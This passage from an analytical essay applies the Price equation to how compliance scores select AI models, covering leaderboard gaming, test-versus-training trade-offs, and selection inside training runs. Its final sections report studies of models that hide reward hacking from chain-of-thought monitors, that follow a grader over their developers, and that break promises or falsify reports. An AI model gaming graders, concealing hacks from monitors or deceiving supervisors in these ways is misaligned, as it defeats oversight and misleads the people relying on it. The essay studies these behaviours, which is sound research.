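Other rules give different results in the same pool. With a pass mark of 0.85 and equal shares for all models that pass, D drops out and A, B and C each get a third of the traffic. Average true compliance rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The average display gap stays at 0.10 because D's gap happened to equal the average, so the whole gain in the average score comes from true compliance. Repeating the round changes none of these figures.

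If all the traffic goes to the top scorer, C receives it. Average true compliance falls to 0.70 and the average score rises to 0.95, an outcome that the proportional rule approaches slowly. The 0.10 rise in the average score combines a 0.05 loss in true compliance with a 0.15 gain in display.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, warns that using a covariance doesn't mean the equation assumes a straight-line relationship. A pass mark makes fitness jump from 0 to 1, and the equation still gives the exact change. Dividing Cov(w, t) by average fitness gives the rise of 0.05 for the pass mark (0.0375 / 0.75) and the fall of 0.05 for the top-scorer rule (−0.0125 / 0.25).

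The pass mark does well here because the worst model also has the lowest score, but it wouldn't do well at every level. A mark of 0.90 leaves A and C, whose average true compliance is still 0.80 but whose average gap is larger, at 0.125. A mark of 0.91 excludes A, the most compliant model, and leaves only C. A buyer who raised the mark to 0.91 to be safe would do as badly as one who takes the top scorer.

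### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

The proportional rule doesn't penalise high true compliance, yet the invented pool loses it after round 7. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of a trait and selection for a trait helps to describe this. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he illustrates it with a child's toy, a closed cylinder holding a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking the toy sorts balls by size, and only the smallest reach the bottom. If those balls are all green, there has been selection of green balls, but selection for smallness. Colour was correlated with size but made no difference to where a ball ended up.

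*From Toys to Games* applies this to living things, where a trait can spread because it helps its bearers survive and reproduce, or only because it is linked to another trait that does. An experimenter can find out which by changing one trait and leaving the other alone, just as painting a large ball green would show that being green doesn't help it through a small hole.

The same test works on the invented models. Suppose C's developer fixes its mistakes in long conversations, which the compliance test leaves out, and raises its true compliance from 0.70 to 0.80. C's score stays at 0.95, its display gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, and its share follows the same path as before. If the developer instead trains C on more test-like prompts, raising its score to 0.96 without changing its true compliance, C gains share faster. So there is selection only for the score. An improvement in true compliance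 increases a model's share only to the extent that it raises the score. In the later rounds there is selection of poor compliance because the top-scoring model happens to comply poorly.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits are perfectly correlated in a population, there can't be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010) rejected the argument in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. Elsewhere, he objected that if the argument were right, biologists would be wasting their time when they run experiments to find out which traits selection favours. He took this absurd consequence as proof that something was wrong with the argument's premises.

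In practice, though, perfect correlation prevents traffic records from separating the effect of true compliance from that of display. With only two models in the pool, as at the insurer, either effect could explain every change in share. AI developers are better placed than most biologists to separate the two by experiment, since they can copy a model, change one aspect of its training and enter both versions in the same test.

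### The dispute over what the equation explains

The Price equation is true by definition, and critics have long objected to it for this reason. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team must always score one more goal than its opponent, which is correct but doesn't help a team win. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless except under restrictive assumptions. Anyone can calculate a slope of fitness on a trait from any data, but the slope has a useful interpretation only if the right kind of process produced the data.

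In the invented pool, the slope of fitness on true compliance, Cov(w, t)/Var(t), falls from 0.5 in the first round to about −0.01 after seven rounds and −0.28 after 22 rounds. The slope falls because the mix of models changes, while the router uses the same rule throughout. It therefore does not measure how much weight the router's rule gives to true compliance.

Price had a similar complaint about his own equation. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that it was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

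Frank defends the equation but agrees that it is a tautology, and notes that he called it one in 1995. He thinks much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different forms, some of which make relationships easier to see. Statisticians still use the analysis of variance even though its components must add up to the total. Gardner answers the football comparison by saying that a child learning the game needs to be told that the team with more goals wins. He thinks the equation's main use is to define selection and transmission so that they apply to any population, and that predictions have to come from a more detailed model.

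The two sides are closer on method than the tone of the argument suggests. Van Veelen's *The Generalized Price Equation* derives a family of Price-like equations, one for each model that might have produced the data, and proposes choosing among them by ordinary statistical criteria. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, a 2025 paper of his, asks that a rule separate the parameters of the model from the state of the population. Frank, for his part, recommends splitting fitness into the effects of several traits where that helps to identify causes. For the score, this means writing fitness as

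w = a·t + b·g,

which turns the selection term into

w̄Δt̄ = a·Var(t) + b·Cov(t, g).

Under the proportional rule, a and b both equal 1 in every round. They describe the rule, while the variance and the covariance describe the pool. Separating the two meets van Veelen's demand and addresses Price's own complaint, and analysts should use this form. If a and b are equal, the rule gives a point of display as much credit as a point of real compliance. Better measurement would reduce b.

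Even then, reading a and b as causes needs further support. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that the terms have a causal meaning only when the analyst adds assumptions about causal structure. In the invented pool, those assumptions hold by construction. In a real pool, models with high scores may also gain share because they are cheaper or more capable. An analyst who left out these differences would then credit the compliance score with an effect it didn't have.

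### What a forecast needs

Frank describes two ways to use the equation. An analyst can start from the shares before and after a round and work out what must have happened, or start from a rule and work out what will happen. The first suits a buyer with good traffic records. The buyer doesn't need to know the rule, but does need each model's share at two dates and an estimate of its true compliance, for example from live audits. The result shows how much of a rise in the average score was real.

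Predicting future rounds requires more information than average true compliance. In the invented pool, this average is 0.750 both at the start and after round 22, but the next round raises it by 0.0074 in the first case and lowers it by 0.0021 in the second. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) explains that the average is enough if there are only two types, because it then determines the share of each, and the calculation can be repeated indefinitely. With more types, many different sets of shares produce the same average, so the forecaster needs further assumptions. For a pool of models, the simplest remedy is to track every model's share, true compliance and display gap.

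Biologists call this problem dynamic insufficiency. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), by van Veelen and colleagues, discusses it as part of a broader case against deriving results from the equation without an explicit model. Frank answers that it isn't a defect of the equation, because any method given the same information and assumptions will yield the same forecast. The forecast for the invented pool supports his point, because everything after the first round came from assuming that the router would keep applying the same rule to the same four models with the same scores. Anyone could have calculated it from the shares alone. The Price equation added an explanation of why the trend reversed.

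Each of those assumptions can fail. The buyer may change the rule, and developers will retrain their models. Scores also vary by chance from one test to the next. Gardner handles this by letting w stand for expected fitness, which removes chance from the selection term but leaves the outcome of any single round uncertain.

New models matter most in a market where leading versions lose share as quickly as they do on OpenRouter. A rival's first model has no ancestor in the pool, so the original equation has no place for it. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to cover such arrivals, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers take a fraction p of the traffic and their average true compliance is t*, then

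Δt̄ = (1 − p) × (change among the existing models) + p × (t* − t̄).

Suppose a fifth invented model with a true compliance of 0.85 enters in the first round and takes 10 percent of the traffic. Average true compliance then rises by 0.9 × 0.0074 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.017. About 60 percent of that rise comes from the new model's arrival, so a buyer who credited all of it to the scoring rule would think the rule more than twice as effective as it was.

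## Separating choice among developers from choice among one developer's models

So far, every model has competed separately, but many developers sell several models. When a router moves traffic to another model, that model may come from the same developer or a different one. A buyer needs to know which, because the remedies differ. If compliant developers are losing traffic, the buyer needs to review its scoring rule. If a developer's less compliant models are taking traffic from its more compliant ones, the developer can also withdraw the less compliant models.

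### The equation for models grouped by developer

The one-level Price equation still works if we treat each developer as a single unit. A developer's true compliance, T, is the average for its models, weighted by traffic, and its fitness, W, is the average of their fitnesses. Then

w̄Δt̄ = Cov(W, T) + E(WΔT).

Here ΔT is the change in a developer's own average. If no individual model changes its behaviour, T can change only because traffic moves between that developer's models. The one-level equation covers this case too, and it makes WΔT equal to the covariance of fitness and true compliance among those models. Substituting this gives the two-level equation:

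w̄Δt̄ = Cov(W, T) + E[Cov_d(w, t)].

Cov(W, T) is the effect of choice among developers. Cov_d(w, t) is the covariance among the models of developer d, and E averages it over developers, weighted by their traffic.

Suppose that in the invented pool, developer X owns models A and C, and developer Y owns B and D. The router again gives each model a fitness proportional to its score.

| Invented developer | Models | Average t | Average score | Covariance of score and t among its models |
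|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A and C | 0.80 | 0.925 | −0.0025 |
| Y | B and D | 0.70 | 0.775 | +0.0075 |

X has both higher average compliance and a higher average score than Y, so choice among developers favours true compliance, with a covariance of 0.00375. Within X, the less compliant model, C, has the higher score, so choice between X's models works against true compliance. Within Y, B is more compliant than D and also has the higher score. The covariances within the two developers average 0.0025, and adding 0.00375 gives the same total as before, 0.00625. Dividing that by the average score of 0.85 again gives a rise of 0.0074 in average true compliance.

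The split is more useful when there are repeated rounds. The next table shows each developer's internal covariance multiplied by its share of traffic, so that each row adds up to the total.

| Rounds completed | Among developers | Inside X | Inside Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.00375 | −0.00125 | +0.00375 | +0.00625 |
| 7 | +0.00047 | −0.00180 | +0.00124 | −0.00009 |
| 22 | −0.00027 | −0.00168 | +0.00003 | −0.00192 |

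The contribution from choice among Y's models fades as D disappears. The contribution from choice among X's models stays negative, and it eventually changes the effect of choice among developers too. As C takes traffic from A, the average compliance of X's traffic falls, and after ten rounds it is below Y's. The router still moves traffic to X because X has the higher average score. If a buyer checked both developers at the start and concluded that X was the safer supplier, that conclusion would hold for about nine rounds.

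### When the grouping has no effect on fitness

A standard objection to reading the equation this way is that it shows selection among developers even though each model's fitness in the example depends only on its own score. The router does not use information about who made a model.

The supposed selection among developers can disappear when only the ownership of the models changes. Suppose X had owned A and D, and Y had owned B and C. Every model would gain or lose the same traffic as before, but both developers would have an average true compliance of 0.75, so the covariance among developers would be zero instead of 0.00375.

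Biologists know this problem from animals that live in groups. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, repeats an example of Sober's in which an animal's fitness depends only on its own height. Groups of tall animals do better than groups of short ones only because they contain more tall animals. Most biologists would say that there is no group selection here, but Price's covariance between groups isn't zero. A review of Okasha's later book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the term "cross-level by-products" for such effects.

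Heisler and Damuth proposed a remedy in 1987, borrowing a method called contextual analysis from the social sciences. It treats the group's average as one more characteristic of each member and asks whether that average helps to predict a member's fitness once the member's own characteristic is known. For the pool, the regression is

w = β₁ × own score + β₂ × developer's average score + error.

Here β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0. Once we know a model's score, knowing its developer doesn't help us predict whether it is chosen, so there is no selection at the level of developers.

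Applying this to compliance requires choosing the characteristic carefully. Suppose an analyst has live audits but not the scores, and regresses fitness on each model's true compliance and its developer's average true compliance. The coefficients are 0.25 and 1.25, so the analyst would attribute half of the total effect to the developers. This is wrong, because the rule hasn't changed. X's models have larger display gaps on average (0.125 against 0.075), and the developer's average partly acts as a proxy for the omitted gap. If the analyst adds each model's own gap to the regression, the coefficient on the developer's average falls to zero.

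If a buyer dropped all of a developer's models after one of them leaked data, that would be a genuine developer effect. C's behaviour would then affect A's share, and β₂ would differ from zero.

Okasha prefers contextual analysis, but "soft selection", which he discusses, makes the choice hard. In soft selection, every group leaves the same number of offspring, and members compete for shares of that number. In his example of fifty animals in five groups, large animals crowd out small ones, and selection lowers the proportion of small animals by 0.21. Price's method attributes all of this to selection within groups, because the groups are equally fit. Contextual analysis splits it into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection, because any animal, large or small, does better among small companions.

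Buyers can create soft selection too. Suppose a company that doesn't want to depend on one supplier always gives X and Y half of its traffic each, and divides each half in proportion to score. B, with its score of 0.85, gets 27.4 percent of all traffic when its developer's other model is D, but would get 23.6 percent if the other model were C. A model's developer therefore affects its share, even though the company never chooses between developers.

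Okasha admits that it sounds odd to find group selection where all groups are equally fit. He replies that "group fitness" can mean either the average success of a group's members or the number of new groups it founds, and that selection among groups clearly requires differences only in the second. He grants that nobody can settle the matter conclusively, because each side can define group selection as it likes. In his later book he made an exception for soft selection, where he favoured Price's method, but other philosophers have disputed that exception.

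An analyst studying a pool of models can use both methods, because they answer different questions. The two-level Price equation divides the change in average compliance into the part due to traffic moving between developers and the part due to traffic moving among each developer's models. Contextual analysis is the better guide to what the buyer is responding to, and so to what would happen if a developer sold or withdrew a model.

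### Choosing among versions before release

Traffic records cover only released models. Before release, developers choose among versions of a model, and if they choose by score, they apply the same kind of selection. Outsiders rarely observe this choice, but a public leaderboard has provided some evidence of it.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets people submit a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited it in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million such contests between January 2024 and April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of live contests from January to March 2025 to find models running under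 false names.

The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta had tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena published ratings only for versions that developers released, so a developer could test many versions and release the one with the highest rating.

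To measure the effect of this, the researchers entered their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In both pairs the margins of error overlap, so luck could explain much of the difference. The researchers' simulations are less informative, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

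Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than rival models.

Arena replied that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also objected that the simulated gains depended on how widely the researchers assumed scores would vary. It estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough on the usual rating scale to win about 51.6 percent of contests against an otherwise equal model. Arena added that fresh votes after release would reduce the gain to zero. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, likewise put the effect at a tenth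 or less of the claimed size.

Arena's answer is convincing about luck, the error from picking the best of many noisy scores. But a version can also win because it suits the people who vote on Arena, and fresh votes from the same people won't remove that advantage. Arena said that helping developers find their best models was good, which is true only if its voters want what other users need. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's initial response avoided the main point, that private testing gives developers a reason to game the ratings.

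Llama 4 is the clearest case. Meta tuned one version to please voters and offered the public another. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also give a reason to expect display gaps to matter more within a developer than between developers. They write that late in development, a company usually has several candidates of similar overall quality that differ in their final training and do well on different tasks. If the same holds for rule-following, true compliance will vary little among the candidates, and choosing by score will mostly reflect differences in display. Extending their point to rule-following is an inference, since Arena's voters judge which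 answer they prefer, not whether a model follows a rule. An analyst would need the scores and true compliance of all 27 variants to calculate the covariance within Meta, but the scores of unreleased variants are private.

Arena has changed its rules only in part. The study recommended first that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and second that it set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. A model that Arena tested before release now carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to the study, Arena had planned this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena also keeps a public list of retired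 models, which addresses another of the study's complaints.

The ratings have also become a bigger business and come closer to measuring compliance. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena launched an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 that uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. The same month, Arena released a new version of its own router, Max. Real sessions should give models less opportunity to merely appear compliant than a fixed set of prompts does. But if developers can test many private variants against such an index before release, they can select for failures that its judges don't notice.

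### Scoring a team or each of its models

Choosing the unit to score becomes harder when models work together. Arena describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software with its tools and other components. Larger systems may use one model to plan, another to write and a third to check. A customer whose address leaks doesn't care which model was at fault, so it seems natural to score the whole system's result.

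Animal breeding offers some support for this. A hen that lays well may also peck its cage-mates, so a breeder who ranks hens one by one can end up with aggressive birds. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family on the cage's results. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) state that the breeding aims were survival and egg production, and that the hens they later observed had intact beaks, which many egg producers trim to limit the damage from pecking.

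Deaths fell a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much better group selection is than individual selection, because Muir didn't also select a line bird by bird from the same starting stock. His comparison line was unselected and lived in single-bird cages.

Two features of the design matter for AI, and the first is kinship. Because the hens in a cage were at least half-sisters, a good result for the cage was evidence about genes that they shared and would pass on. A team made up of copies of one model gives even better evidence about that model, because its members are identical. A team of models from rival developers gives much weaker evidence about each member, because a poor model can benefit from good teammates. Suppose two models handle each request in turn, both must follow the rule, and their mistakes are independent. In the invented pool, B working with C would then comply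 in 56 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.70), and D working with A in 54 percent (0.60 × 0.90). The teams' results differ by only 2 points, although B is 20 points more compliant than D.

A buyer can deal with this by rotating models through different teams and using contextual analysis to separate a model's own effect from its teammates'. This soon becomes expensive, because twelve models in three roles can form 1,728 different teams and every new release adds more.

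The other feature is that Muir counted deaths and eggs in working cages. This left practically no display gap, since a dead hen can't pass for a live one. A team of models, however, can score higher on a test than it complies in use, and teamwork can make that gap larger. Under the same assumptions, two copies of A comply in 81 percent of cases and also score 81 percent on the test. Two copies of C comply in 49 percent of cases but score 90 percent, so C's gap grows from 25 points to 41. Copies of one model will often fail on the same requests, which would bring these figures closer to those of a single model. The C team would still score higher on the test, even though the A team would comply far more often in live use.

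The same applies to a buyer who treats each developer as a cage and allocates traffic by the average score of its models. If X keeps its traffic evenly split between A and C, X ends up with all the traffic and average true compliance settles at 0.80, above the 0.70 that the model-by-model rule approaches. But X can raise its average score from 0.925 to 0.95 by withdrawing A, its most compliant model. If the buyer measured true compliance instead, X would do best by withdrawing C, and average true compliance would reach 0.90. Muir's result therefore supports scoring teams on their ordinary work much more than it supports running the usual test on a team. Buyers who assemble their own teams also need records of each model's actions, because a team score doesn't show which model to replace.

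### A multilevel equation for firms

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes a multilevel Price equation for the governance of AI inside firms. It concerns a firm's economic performance, π, not compliance. In this model, people and AI agents belong to groups, such as departments or firms, and groups whose members perform well tend to expand. Harré splits the change in average performance into selection among groups, selection among the people in each group, selection among its AI agents, and cross terms that link people's fitness to AI agents' performance and AI agents' fitness to people's performance.

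The cross terms, which are covariances between one agent's fitness and another's performance, don't follow from Price's equation. Dividing the covariance inside a firm by type of agent gives one covariance for people, one for AI agents, and a term for the difference between the two types' averages. The cross terms need a separate causal model of how the agents affect each other. The idea behind them is sensible, since an employee's career may depend on how well an AI assistant works, and a firm may keep an AI system because skilled staff make it look good. Contextual analysis would be a more suitable starting point, because it estimates the effect of an agent's companions directly.

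Harré's equation also has no term for agents that change their own behaviour, although the paper stresses that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds while people take days or weeks. For AI, this adaptation could have a larger effect than everything the equation includes.

In discussing how rules spread, Harré draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to punish repeat offenders more heavily. Harré adds such penalties to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. After k betrayals, the next one adds λk years to a player's jail sentence. Once λk exceeds one year, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. A buyer could similarly increase the penalty each time a developer's models break a rule. But k counts only detected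 violations, and the test misses most of C's breaches, so C's record would stay nearly clean.

The paper's case studies are narratives, although it presents them as empirical. In one, Amazon's scheduling software gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which technically complied with company policy and improved efficiency figures. Absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and the company abandoned the system. Harré plausibly interprets this as selection against rules that ignore the people they affect, but estimating a covariance requires outcome data from many firms with different rules, and the paper doesn't estimate any of its terms.

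Harré's work suggests that a scoring rule's success depends on the performance it produces minus the cost of running it, including monitoring. Buyers also compete with each other. A company that pays for live audits has higher costs than a rival that relies on a cheap test, so the rival may grow faster if customers or the public bear most of the harm from breaches. The cheap test would then spread even though it selects worse models.

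## Adding the effect of retraining on the score

So far, the models have mostly stayed the same while traffic moved among them. Under that assumption, even a fairly inaccurate test can improve a pool a good deal. In an example Matt MacDermott gave in March 2025, a developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI system, and 10 percent of them produce an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The developer has a test that 90 percent of aligned systems pass and 90 percent of misaligned ones fail. If the developer trains 1,000 systems from ideas drawn at random, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned systems, 90 also pass. Half of the systems that pass are therefore aligned, compared with 10 percent of all the candidates.

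### Filtering by a test and training on it

In that calculation, the developer uses the test as a filter, discarding any system that fails and starting again with another idea. The developer could instead include passing the test in each system's training objective. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned system that fails is very close to a misaligned system that passes, so a small adjustment to its weights can make it pass. Training will probably find that adjustment before the much larger change that would make the system aligned. Nearly every system then passes, and only about 10 percent of them are aligned.

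MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. A donor who stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker. If the donor first puts up a poster announcing the sentence, people who speak no French will look up the translation. The insurer's model Birch, whose developer trained it on prompts similar to those in the test, is like someone who has read the poster.

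One commenter pointed out that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, whereas the example treats them as independent. MacDermott agreed that filtering helps only if some ideas work and others don't. Filtering also does little when aligned systems are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of candidates are aligned and an aligned one is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, about 2 percent of those that pass are aligned. Another commenter suggested combining several independent tests. In the original example, a second test as accurate as the first would raise the aligned proportion from 50 to 90 percent, provided the two tests made unrelated mistakes.

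A longer reply disputed the conclusion that a developer should never train on such a test. It started from Bayes' rule, which holds whatever the training method:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio smaller, but it may also improve the odds before the test. MacDermott's filter turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Suppose training on the test made every system pass, so that the test became useless, but also made 60 percent of systems aligned. The developer would then do better than by filtering. If training made only 30 percent of them aligned, filtering would be better. Filtering also requires the developer to train between five and six systems, on average, to get one that passes, because only 18 percent do. The disagreement is about whether training on a particular test mostly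 improves behaviour in general or mostly teaches the system to pass, which has to be measured case by case.

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours some training of this kind. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) It points out that developers already train on stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's rating of an answer, and that current models behave well in most contexts. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. John Wentworth makes the same objection about outputs, arguing that rewarding answers that look good makes the remaining failures harder to notice. The essay accepts this danger and concludes that developers should divide their tests between training and evaluation, since a test is much more useful for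 evaluation if nobody has trained on it.

### Why a filter can help when picking the winner does harm

MacDermott's result is compatible with the one from the invented pool of four models, where giving all the traffic to the top scorer lowered average true compliance from 0.75 to 0.70. MacDermott's result applies to a filter, which works like a pass mark, so points above the line have no effect. Those points do affect the outcome when a buyer takes the top scorer, because they determine which model that is.

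The danger of taking the top scorer also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one candidate in 200 is a misaligned system trained on so much test-like material that it outscores everything else. The chance that at least one such system is present is 2.5 percent among five candidates, 39 percent among a hundred and 92 percent among five hundred. A buyer who takes the top scorer will choose such a system whenever one is present, while a buyer who picks at random from those that pass will still get an aligned system about half the time, however many candidates there are.

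Real developers do something in between. MacDermott concedes that they usually try to get the highest score they can and use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. The more they do this, the more their testing resembles training.

### When developers respond to the score

The transmission term in the Price equation measures how retraining changes true compliance. Suppose that after one proportional round in the four-model pool, every developer retrains its model on test-like prompts. Each model's true compliance falls by 0.01, perhaps because the model gets worse at long conversations, and its display gap grows by 0.03. The selection term is still +0.0074, and the transmission term is −0.01 because every model loses the same amount of true compliance. Average true compliance therefore falls by about 0.0026.

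The table compares this case with three others. In each of them, the router sets the new shares using the old scores, and any retraining happens afterwards.

| Retraining after the round | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average true compliance | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0074 | 0 | +0.0074 | +0.0103 |
| All four models, on test-like prompts | +0.0074 | −0.0100 | −0.0026 | +0.0303 |
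| Only C, on test-like prompts | +0.0074 | −0.0028 | +0.0046 | +0.0159 |
| Only D, to fix a fault the test found | +0.0074 | +0.0309 | +0.0382 | +0.0412 |

The last row shows the favourable case. Suppose D's developer reads its failed answers and finds that half of them failed because D accepts a surname and a postcode as proof of identity. The developer fixes this, and the fix works as well in ordinary conversations as in the test. D's true compliance rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and its score from 0.70 to 0.85, so its display gap stays at 0.10. The fix raises average true compliance about four times as much as the round of selection did, even though D has only a fifth of the traffic.

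The average score rises in all four cases, but true compliance falls only when all four developers train on test-like prompts. In that case, the average score rises almost three times as much as when nobody retrains.

The balance also depends on how many rounds of selection happen between retrainings. A router that updates its shares daily could complete seven rounds before a retraining, gaining 0.026 of true compliance. If the retraining then lowered true compliance by 0.01, most of that gain would remain. If a ministry chooses only once every three years, its suppliers might release six new versions between decisions. If each version lowered true compliance by 0.01, the total loss of 0.06 would be about eight times the gain from one round of selection.

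### Selection inside a training run

Developers now do a growing share of retraining by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Selection therefore also happens inside a single model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the possible answers as a population. An answer's fitness, ω, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and the change in the average level of a trait, s, is

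ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

The Price equation applies here again, but its second term, transmission, is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the answer alone, because a given answer has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it. A change that counts as transmission in the pool can therefore result from selection among one model's answers. A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

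Their main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 percent, and trained three copies of the model in each condition. They then gave each copy 512 questions with wrong hints to test whether changing the hint changed the answer.

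When hints had been right at most a quarter of the time in training, the copies ignored them. When hints had been right half the time, one of the three copies followed almost every wrong hint, and at 75 and 90 percent two of the three did. This makes sense because, with four options, a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess, so a model that can't yet do the sums earns more reward by copying it. A copy trained with 90 percent accurate hints could score about 90 percent by following them, then get every question wrong when the hints were wrong. A control group trained without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99 percent of questions correctly, so the same reward can also produce the favourable case.

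The Price equation accounted for the final change in hint-following to within 0.016 on average. It could not have predicted which copies would go wrong, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes after they happen. As a possible remedy, they suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait.

### When training reaches the model's reasoning

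Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that acted directly on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The unwanted trait was reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

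If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A compliance score based on how much a model talks about cheating would have improved considerably during this run, while true compliance fell and the display gap widened.

Google studied only one small run, and the reported comparison covers what the model wrote, not how often it hacked. There is therefore stronger evidence that this training made the model say less about hacking than that it made the model hack more. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment that supports the first conclusion. Researchers trained a model on coding tasks while penalising signs of hacking in its chain of thought, and it learned to hack without making this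 obvious in its reasoning.

### Models that learn to follow the grader

Training can also teach a model to work out what the grader wants and do that, whatever the task. This is difficult to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers further trained two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows which authority the model follows.

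They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, produced a similar pattern.

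The researchers had first used the method on coding style choices with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and then extended it to honesty. For the style tests, they made 36 specially trained copies of each of four o3 versions and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the later versions behaved much as the earlier ones had. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two, a difference the researchers could not explain.

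The method also worked reasonably well on models with a known bias. It correctly identified the models that the researchers had trained to please the grader or the company's leaders, but was less reliable for one trained to please users. Two models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards also shifted further towards the grader's preference, as expected. In a test of coding style, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

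Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this experiment. On tasks designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late versions of o3 both discussed the grader openly in 30 to 32 percent of cases, although their behaviour depended on the grader to very different degrees.

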